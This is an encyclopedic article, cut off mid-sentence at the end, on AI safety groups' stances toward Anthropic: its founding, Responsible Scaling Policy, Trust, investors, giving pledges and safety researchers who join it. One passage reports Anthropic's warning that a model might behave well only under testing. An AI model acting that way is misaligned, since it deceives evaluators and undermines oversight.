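# Stances of AI safety organizations toward Anthropic and other cautious developers

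## Anthropic, the safety movement and the range of positions

Anthropic is an American company that builds the Claude family of AI models. It is a frontier developer, meaning it trains models at or near the limit of current capability, and it has long warned that such models could cause a catastrophe. The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, charities, donors and campaigners who try to prevent one. Its central technical concern is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Many in the movement most fear superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

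Anthropic and its critics in the movement agree on much of this, but they disagree about whether people who believe it should be building frontier models at all. Some members of the movement have invested in Anthropic or gone to work there. Others want the law to end all frontier development, with no exemption for a cautious developer, meaning one with a reputation for taking catastrophic risk more seriously than its rivals. Members of the movement also disagree about whether Anthropic deserves that reputation.

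### The break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research until shortly before Anthropic's founding in 2021, and his sister Daniela was its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), and seven people are considered founders. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough and did not trust it to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. These recollections were published five years after Anthropic's founding.

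Anthropic launched publicly on 28 May 2021 with $124 million from investors, several of whom supported the safety movement (Anthropic, 2021). Building large models was part of its plan from the start. It planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on, and it listed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, among the team's earlier work.

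### Why a safety company builds frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early defence of that plan, and it starts from a forecast of rapid AI progress. In 2019 several of the company's future founders had worked out scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. The computation going into the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and Anthropic expected it to grow roughly another thousandfold over the next five years. For comparison, it attributed the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mostly to an increase of about 250 times. It argued that public facts supported a better than 10 percent chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It acknowledged that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but wrote that "we have to prepare for the outcomes we anticipate".

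To justify taking part in AI development, Anthropic needs more than a forecast of rapid progress. It needs a claim about its counterfactual impact, the difference a person or company makes compared with what would have happened without them. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that staying out either deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. Critics reply that Anthropic's founders are poorly placed to call this progress inevitable, because they hastened it by leading the training of GPT-3 and publishing the scaling laws. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how AI would have developed since 2020 without them, but it matters to whether Anthropic does more good than harm. Its presence does little harm if rivals would have reached the same models at the same time, and any good it does is then a gain, but if rivals would have been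 slower, its research and example have to make up for the lost time.

The next part of the argument is that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic conceded that this does not follow from a taste for experiments, because one could imagine useful work on small models. It gave four reasons for thinking otherwise:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level.
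- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself against a written list of principles; another is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods behave as models grow.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it.

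Anthropic added that renting access to another company's model would not be enough, since interpretability research (reverse-engineering what happens inside a model) and experiments with training require control of the system itself. It acknowledged that safety-minded researchers who build frontier models may speed up the arrival of dangerous ones, and that those who hold back too far end up studying obsolete systems. As an example of restraint, it cited the first Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research but did not release until the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

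The last consideration is a careful company's influence on other developers and on law. Race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster because the others are moving, usually work against caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can make them work partly in favour of caution, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other developers can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to compete for staff. He writes that he asked recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He does not name the companies or the practices, so this is difficult to check. The evidence of influence on law is firmer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance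 research institute GovAI, finds that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, though whether those laws make anyone much safer is a separate question. Amodei also partly accepts the main objection, that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### If alignment proves very hard

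In 2023 Anthropic declined to say how difficult alignment would be and planned for three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the remaining dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, where the company expected its research to matter most, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can avert it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than humans, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems".

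For that last case, the company promised to gather as much evidence as it could that safety techniques would fail, and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the situation were only nearly that bad, the effort might instead go into safety research while AI progress was halted. Anthropic also said it should always act as though it might be in such a scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

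It did not say how much evidence would be sufficient, or who would judge. It also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed, because a model that had only learned to behave well in tests would look like a safe one. Interpretability was the company's main hope for telling the two apart. Critics have since treated the passage as a promise. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the passage committed Anthropic to pessimistic assumptions, and that staff and applicants should regard the company as an ordinary frontier lab.

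### The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, ties safety measures to model capability. The original version defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections, called AI Safety Levels, needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each one. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It requires a public roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on the company's models. The chief executive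 and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway. Anthropic still commits to delay, for instance when it has a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

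Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which permits its directors to weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns but does not make them answerable to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust adds some of that accountability by changing who chooses the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect and remove part of the board. The number of directors they elect was to grow in stages from one of five to two and then three, a majority, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trustees do not run the company day to day, but they receive notice of certain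 actions that could significantly alter it. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. The company called the arrangement an experiment.

By late 2026 Anthropic wanted frontier development to slow down but not stop. Amodei called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would, among other things, limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors with little or no human involvement. On 30 November the company delayed its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it pushed back the training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delayed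 release.

### The organizations

Two of the organizations in these disputes supply money and people. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find ways to do the most good. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in the same movement, has recommended Anthropic to engineers who want to work on AI safety.

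The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the oldest of the groups that want frontier development to stop. According to MIRI's history, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky soon concluded that aligning such a system would be a problem, and the institute worked on alignment for most of two decades before its leaders lost hope of solving it in time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems.

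*A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published by the newsletter Transformer in November 2025, describes three younger campaigns. ControlAI, an offshoot of the startup Conjecture, began in 2023 and lobbies politicians. It has persuaded members of both houses of the British parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the same year, is a network of local groups that hold small, lawful protests. Stop AI, founded in 2024 by Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, is the most radical.

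### From investment to civil disobedience

Investors and grant-makers can fund a cautious developer directly. If they accept Anthropic's argument, they have a reason to do so, since a careful company that cannot afford frontier models cannot study them or set an example with them. Funders who reject the forecast behind that argument will think the money speeds up the race.

People concerned about AI safety can also work at Anthropic. The argument for doing so is again about counterfactual impact. A safety researcher there can experiment on systems that outsiders cannot access, and if she turns the job down, it may go to someone who cares less about the danger. According to Nolan, most of the company's early employees came from the safety movement. Critics worry that these employees' work and reputations help the company compete, whatever they work on.

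A third position is that support for Anthropic should depend on how well it keeps the promises it made in documents such as the RSP. Such support can be lost, and by November 2026 some prominent figures in a previously sympathetic field had turned against the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Nolan also reports that, days before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

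Anthropic's conduct matters much less to groups that oppose all frontier development by legal means. MIRI (2026) holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods. On that view, careful and careless developers lack the same knowledge, and better safeguards or a better board would not provide it. MIRI and ControlAI make this case mainly to policymakers. PauseAI also holds street protests but stays within the law.

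According to PauseAI, Stop AI exists because its founders wanted to take illegal direct action and PauseAI's leaders refused to let them. In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI members, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Stop AI also treats much of the safety movement as an opponent. Transformer reports that a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference that same month and called the chair of Anthropic's Trust a murderer.

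### Pause, conditional halt and permanent ban

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "capability restraint" to mean any effort to slow, limit or stop frontier development. The term is useful because it covers proposals that differ considerably in whether and how the restraint would end.

A pause is temporary, and in its simplest form it ends on a set date. FLI's 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones; he compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. PauseAI also calls for a "temporary pause" on training the most powerful general systems, but its proposal is close to a conditional halt, because training could resume only when developers can show that it is safe.

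A conditional halt has no fixed end date and lasts until a stated condition is met. MIRI wants AI development to stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes an enforced agreement between states to halt development, which would still let people use current, safe AI applications. FLI moved to a similar position in October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. ControlAI also campaigns for a prohibition, and a plan it published in 2024 set the initial term at twenty years.

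Stop AI seeks a permanent ban on superintelligence, with no condition that would lift it. Stop AI and MIRI both want frontier training to stop now, but they disagree about the goal, because MIRI's condition leaves room for a superintelligence that humanity has learned to align.

Anthropic's "pacing" is none of these, since it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It does count as capability restraint, which is one reason we can infer little about someone's view of the company just from knowing that they favour slowing AI down.

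Individual organizations also take more than one position. 80,000 Hours has sent engineers to Anthropic while ranking AI catastrophe among the most pressing problems in the world. FLI has asked for both a pause and a conditional halt, and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round. Anthropic trains frontier models and asks legislators to limit how fast companies may improve them. Amodei writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

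## The early investors and effective-altruist funders

Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds, and both lead investors donated to efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe. The first round was led by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, and the second by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Dustin Moskovitz also invested early, and by November 2026 he was publicly asking the company to slow down.

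### The rounds of 2021 and 2022

Anthropic launched in May 2021 with $124 million from its first round. Besides Tallinn, Anthropic's announcement lists Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors. It does not include each investor's contribution.

The second round was much larger. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates it to 29 April 2022, when the company had about 40 staff. Anthropic named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part, and Tallinn invested again, but Moskovitz is not listed. According to Fortune (2025), FTX put in $500 million, or about 86 percent of the round. Tallinn has since pointed out that FTX's shares carried no votes.

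FTX collapsed later that year, and Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud. FTX's stake in Anthropic sold for $884 million in 2024, which went towards repaying FTX's customers. The collapse also hurt charities. Some had relied on grants promised by Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, and some grants it had already paid were clawed back. Nonprofits that now expect money from Anthropic's staff still remember this, according to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

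### Tallinn's case for investing

Critics often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if he is so worried about it. In a 2025 online discussion about whether Anthropic's founders and early supporters had sped up the technology they feared, he wrote that his policy is roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He noted that Moskovitz and FLI had followed similar policies in practice.

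Part of his defence is that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so he does not think a refusal from him would have stopped Anthropic or left it short of funds. In most of the alternative histories he considers, venture capital firms fund the company from the start, as they did several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff. He thinks the founders might even have got a better price for their shares. As he understands it, they took money from people like him to keep venture capitalists' desire for profit from playing a big part in their early strategy.

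That explanation is slightly at odds with the rest. If the founders chose Tallinn to limit the influence of the profit motive, then his money had an effect that a venture capitalist's would not have had. That effect may have been good, but it would mean he was less replaceable than the first part of the defence requires.

His other two reasons concern the returns. The richer he is, the more he gives away, and he thinks his giving matters most if AI progresses fastest. This makes the investment a kind of hedge, because his shares would gain the most value when safety groups most need money, and lose value if AI stalls and the danger is less urgent. But a donation that arrives during very rapid progress leaves less time to train researchers or finish difficult research, so a dollar may do less for safety then than it would have done earlier.

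Tallinn concedes that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which says that a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. One worried investor who stays out of AI may change very little, because someone else will buy the shares, but if all such investors and the engineers who trust their judgment stay out, the effect could be considerable. Tallinn raised the point because Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written extensively about decision theory, had recently said that he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

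Dai does not base his refusal on that theory. He suspects that one person's decision is tied to very few other people's, and he says he is confused about how to apply such theories in practice. He refused because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of human extinction. He also worried that owning the shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

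The concern about signalling also made Tallinn hesitate, and he discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI around the time he invested. He is unsure, but accepts that Anthropic may have recruited its first staff more easily because it could point to investors who shared their worries. This seems to be the weakest part of his position, because a venture capital firm could have supplied the same money but not the same reassurance to safety researchers deciding whether to join.

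He also does not claim to know that his funding of safety work makes up for his funding of AI development. He says similar doubts, about whether a grant does good or harm overall, come up repeatedly in debates at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his donations. He invested partly out of concern for humanity's survival, but when he tries to imagine a world in which he had declined, he says only that it is not "obviously better".

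### Moskovitz and the grantmaker he pays for

Moskovitz has moved further from the company. He was once a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a statement from him that The New York Times published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said. He added that AI was moving too fast and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

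By then Amodei was also calling for a slower pace, but Moskovitz differs from him in counting Anthropic among the companies that are racing. Moskovitz did not ask Anthropic to stop training models, or to slow down while its rivals carried on, so he was asking for much less than the halt that MIRI and FLI want. This was his second such disappointment, as he had funded OpenAI in its early days and fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business.

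It is not entirely clear where the shares went. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that they were worth roughly $500 million and went to Moskovitz's own charity, but his spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. By the time of the stock market debut, the stake was worth billions. The transfer removed the couple's personal profit, but the nonprofit would still have more money to spend if Anthropic's share price rose.

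Moskovitz was speaking for himself and his wife, and Open Philanthropy is a separate organization with its own staff and chief executive. Anthropic did not list Open Philanthropy as an investor in either round, although Open Philanthropy had made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy's researchers recommend grants, and the couple give their money through their foundation, Good Ventures. The couple's wishes still affect Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a few areas that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving, and Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would be stricter about grants likely to take up the foundation's limited time. Open Philanthropy later renamed itself Coefficient Giving, partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures and attract other donors.

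The closest thing to an official statement on Anthropic came from Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) told him that some people saw his organization as the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied that it was "definitely not" that, and that it did not have the same personal stake as others in the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He did not judge Anthropic's conduct or call for it to slow down, so there is little basis for treating Moskovitz's statement as Coefficient's policy.

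Berger's denial is about how the organization makes decisions, but the personal ties remain. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

### The founders' pledges and the matched gifts

Early investors put far less money into Anthropic than its founders and staff say they will give away. The company sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. All seven co-founders have promised 80 percent of their personal stakes to philanthropy. Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences.

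Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, puts the founders' combined holding at roughly 1.69 billion shares. Eighty percent of that is about 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion.

The promise is not legally binding. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. They can also give generously without losing much power. A special share gives the seven of them together 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each founder helps direct those votes as long as he or she keeps at least 2 percent of the ordinary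 shares he or she had at the offering. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has separate power over the board.

Anthropic matches its employees' gifts, which gives them an extra incentive to donate. About half of the staff take part. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), it pays the match in a separate type of stock called Class N.

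Suppose an early employee pledges 1,000 shares. Anthropic adds 3,000, so the charity receives 4,000. If a Class N share is worth as much as an ordinary one, the gift is worth $332,000 at the offering price, of which the employee supplied $83,000. If a newer colleague pledges the same number, Anthropic adds only 1,000, and the charity receives 2,000 shares worth $166,000. Because the company matches in shares, the gift's value rises and falls with the market. At the closing price on 23 November, $87.64, the first employee's charity would have held shares worth about $350,600.

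Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. The estimate used a share price of $95. At the offering price, the match would cost about $46 billion. The average match is therefore about 2.3 to one, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate. Other shareholders bear the cost, since each new share slightly reduces their portion of the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors included the giving as a non-cash expense.

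Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. The shares are worth about $70 billion at the offering price, but the company has not said when the fund will start to pay out.

Little of this money was available immediately. After a share sale, insiders usually accept a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most holders, until mid-May 2027, but could end sooner once the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though they may be able to sell some shares after around 180. Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their stock until the spring. Some already have cash because Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026.

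Charities may have to wait even after the lock-up ends, because many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, which let donors hand over shares now and choose the recipients later. The law doesn't require these funds to pay out a minimum amount each year.

### Whether the money softens criticism

Coefficient will give away about $2 billion in 2026, according to Berger's figures. The Next Web reports that roughly half of that is a single allocation to global health charities, which Coefficient described as a one-off surge. Employees' pledges and the match together are more than thirty times Coefficient's 2026 total. Much of the employees' money may go to medicine or animal welfare, but even a small share could greatly increase the budgets of AI safety groups, including some that exist to scrutinize Anthropic.

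A nonprofit that hopes for money from Anthropic's staff may have a conflict of interest even if nobody gives it orders. It may go easy on the company, criticize OpenAI more harshly or adjust its policy proposals to suit potential donors. Those donors might have welcomed criticism, but the nonprofit cannot be sure of that. Outsiders may then discount its work, including the honest part.

A second version of the argument is that if donors give to groups that share their outlook, those groups will grow while others stay small, even if nobody censors themselves. Sceptics reply that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold varied opinions, that some probably dislike the company's recent choices, and that drug company employees donate to critics of the drug industry. Proponents answer that the argument only requires most donors to lean the same way.

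The conflict is most serious for groups that might check Anthropic's safety claims. The February 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy recommends outside reviews and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on it, has acknowledged that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic might therefore still depend on donations from shareholders.

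Transformer found that these nonprofits handle the problem differently. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it has been stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

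If the money softens criticism, groups that want a halt should find it hard to get. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, the American counterpart of PauseAI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". MIRI staff have also attacked Open Philanthropy. Before the share sale, Transformer wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI would receive little from sales of Anthropic's stock.

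Elmore's case is evidence that one halt group has gone without Coefficient's money, but it is much weaker evidence of why. A funder with no connection to Anthropic might also turn her down because it thinks that protests do not work or that a pause would be a mistake. Separating those explanations would require comparing Coefficient's decisions with those of funders who hold similar views about AI but have no ties to the company.

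Some facts count against a simple version of the charge. The Center for AI Safety's coalition spoke out against Anthropic just before the shares began trading, when critics had the most future donations to lose. FLI called for its prohibition even though Tallinn co-founded FLI. Moskovitz himself criticized Anthropic, though only after he had given up the personal profit. Transformer, which made much of the case against this funding, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

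There is less evidence about Anthropic's staff. By March 2026 they had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians who favour AI safety laws. These donations show that they will fund efforts to regulate their own industry, but are weak evidence of independence from their employer, which had given $20 million to a group that backs two of the same politicians. The donations also don't show whether staff would fund a campaign to shut down frontier training.

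Coefficient has accepted part of the criticism. In October 2025 it published a post that acknowledged its "concentrated share" of the money in AI safety and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. New donors will correct fewer of them if they come mainly from Anthropic and take Coefficient's advice. Berger has said he does not expect his organization to dominate the new giving, and has "basically no idea" how much of it will come to Coefficient, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. Coefficient has made no comparable reply to Elmore's accusation. Its statement for the Transformer article that reports the accusation is about raising money from more donors.

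## Safety researchers who join Anthropic, and one who left

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, left MIRI for Anthropic in January 2023. He had spent three years at MIRI after a period at OpenAI, and he was fairly pessimistic about the danger from AI. He found the latest language models frightening and wanted to be closer to them while he worked out what to do. He took a safety role, a job meant to reduce the danger from AI. Most arguments for joining Anthropic out of concern about AI apply much less well to people in capabilities roles, who make the models more powerful.

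Hubinger said the move did not mean that he had anything in particular against MIRI, where he kept an affiliation, or that he endorsed everything Anthropic did. He planned to continue his theoretical research alongside experiments, and he said his beliefs about AI safety had not changed much. He admired Anthropic's safety research and its restraint in not publishing some of its capabilities work, but he thought the capabilities work did harm by increasing competition between developers.

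He reconciled these views by arguing that pessimists have reason to gamble. If disaster is likely anyway, a plan that might make things somewhat worse can be worth trying if it might also make them much better. Building frontier models to study them and influence other companies could be such a plan. MIRI's leaders are more pessimistic than Hubinger but reject it, because a gamble also needs a realistic chance of paying off. Hubinger thought Anthropic's strategy was reasonable but was quite uncertain about it.

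Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for a think tank, explaining in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his work no longer involved much grantmaking. He planned to study which AI capabilities could cause a global catastrophe, how to spot them early and how to handle them safely. In January 2025 he moved to Anthropic, where he worked on the same problems and later defended the company's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. His case is a poor guide to those of ordinary researchers because, as a co-founder of the field's largest funder and the husband of Anthropic's president, he could expect more influence there than they could.

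### The advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has become more wary of jobs at AI companies, though it still recommends some of them. In June 2023, its *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* described this work as an important option whose impact was hard to assess, and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance among the advantages. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events over the following year had made the organization more concerned, and that in May 2024 it decided to update its advice. That spring, several senior safety researchers had left OpenAI, and the public learned that OpenAI had used financial incentives to stop departing staff from criticizing it.

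80,000 Hours' revised guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It says that some readers could do more good at a frontier AI company than anywhere else, and that some jobs there might be extremely harmful. The guide no longer lists influence over governance among the main advantages. It now says that wanting to change a company's culture or decisions probably should not be a big reason for joining, although it could be a bonus.

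Most of the advice depends on the type of job. The guide favours alignment and interpretability research, some governance work, designing safety policies, and information security, including protecting models from theft. It argues that someone in one of these roles can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is increasing it. It says the vast majority of other jobs, including sales, fundraising and communications, mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer. It recommends avoiding them unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structure enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

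This allows for a capabilities job at an unusually responsible company, and many of Anthropic's supporters see it as one. The guide notes that AI Lab Watch, a site that compared companies' safety practices, gave Anthropic the highest overall score. But it warns that all these companies face the same commercial pressure, which will make their behaviour more alike.

Some applicants argue that if they turn down a harmful job, someone else will do it anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak, because a company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and because more work gets done when more talented people are available. The same reasoning supports taking a safety job, since a strong safety researcher also adds something her replacement would not. The choice of role therefore matters more than the replaceability argument suggests.

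As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours' guide still directed readers who had weighed the arguments to a list of openings at frontier AI companies, and it counted Anthropic among the leading ones. It advises anyone who takes such a job to keep friends outside the company and be financially ready to quit. It warns that companies have suggested other roles to people who applied for safety work. The guide discloses that Karnofsky co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and that his wife owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

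Some critics think safety roles are a mistake too. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no lab has a workable way to align AI that is smarter than humans, and that one more researcher is unlikely to make much difference. A researcher who did find something important might also be under a strict agreement not to take it outside the company. This last objection applies less to Anthropic, which often publishes its safety research, than to a company that keeps such research secret.

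In early 2025, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argued that people who join a lab to influence it usually end up adopting its values, and that their friends become less willing to oppose the lab. Her generous guess was that one in ten would stay committed to the original aim. Others replied that many effective altruists who took well-paid jobs to fund charities seem to have kept their values, and that a single employee in the right place could warn the public about a hidden danger. Neither side had data, and the comparison with well-paid jobs elsewhere is imperfect because employers such as banks do not usually try to persuade their staff that working there is the best way to prevent a catastrophe.

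### Carlsmith's case for joining

Carlsmith makes the fullest public case for joining in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published on 3 November 2025. He had led a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He showed the essay to communications staff at both organizations before publishing it, but the views in it are his own.

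His new job was to help design Claude's constitution, or model spec, which sets out how Claude should behave and what character it should have. He acknowledged the argument that this work does little to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the danger from misalignment may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not help much with those. He gave this some weight, but replied that obedient systems could also be dangerous if their instructions were flawed. He thought the document's content might also affect other risks, such as misuse by people seeking power. He also thought his background suited the work, and he expected to learn a lot about how companies develop frontier models.

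Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, even counting its contribution to racing and faster AI progress. He argues that a frontier developer can do useful things that outsiders cannot, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. Most of his examples, such as safety research on the most advanced models and better norms for the industry, also appear in Anthropic's own case for building such models. He feels worse about the present AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

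His footnotes weaken this comparison. Without Anthropic, many of its staff might be doing safety research elsewhere or working for governments. He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to take good actions that would badly damage its business. He is therefore most confident about the benefits that cost the company less, such as doing research and setting an example, whereas slowing down at a critical moment could be very expensive. He calls his view a "first-pass" one and is less sure of it than he would like to be.

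Carlsmith does not think his own decision to join Anthropic depends on whether the company is good overall. By default, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is doing, so someone who works for a harmful company should expect to do harm. But the work a person does there can outweigh this. He gives Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another safety researcher at Anthropic, as examples of people who seem to him to be doing the right thing whether or not the company is good overall. He acknowledges the further moral question of whether it is permissible to join a harmful institution even when doing so has good consequences, and he relies partly on intuition to answer it.

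This step is much more convincing for safety roles than for capabilities roles. A researcher who makes Claude easier to monitor may reduce the danger even if Anthropic increases it. Making Claude more capable contributes directly to what might make the company harmful, so the case for taking a capabilities role depends on Anthropic being good for the world overall. Carlsmith is least sure about that part of the argument.

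Another objection is that people worried about AI should work on restraining capabilities, and should do so from outside the companies they want to restrain. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important but does not think it should be the only priority. Many proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for technical safety research, so somebody has to do that research. He also thinks insiders can help bring about restraint, such as by providing credible evidence of danger or persuading their company to support regulation. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a pause in order to solve alignment, but it does not answer the claim that a particular person would achieve more by campaigning, which depends on that person's skills and on how many people already do each kind of work.

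He then turns to the costs of going to Anthropic in particular:

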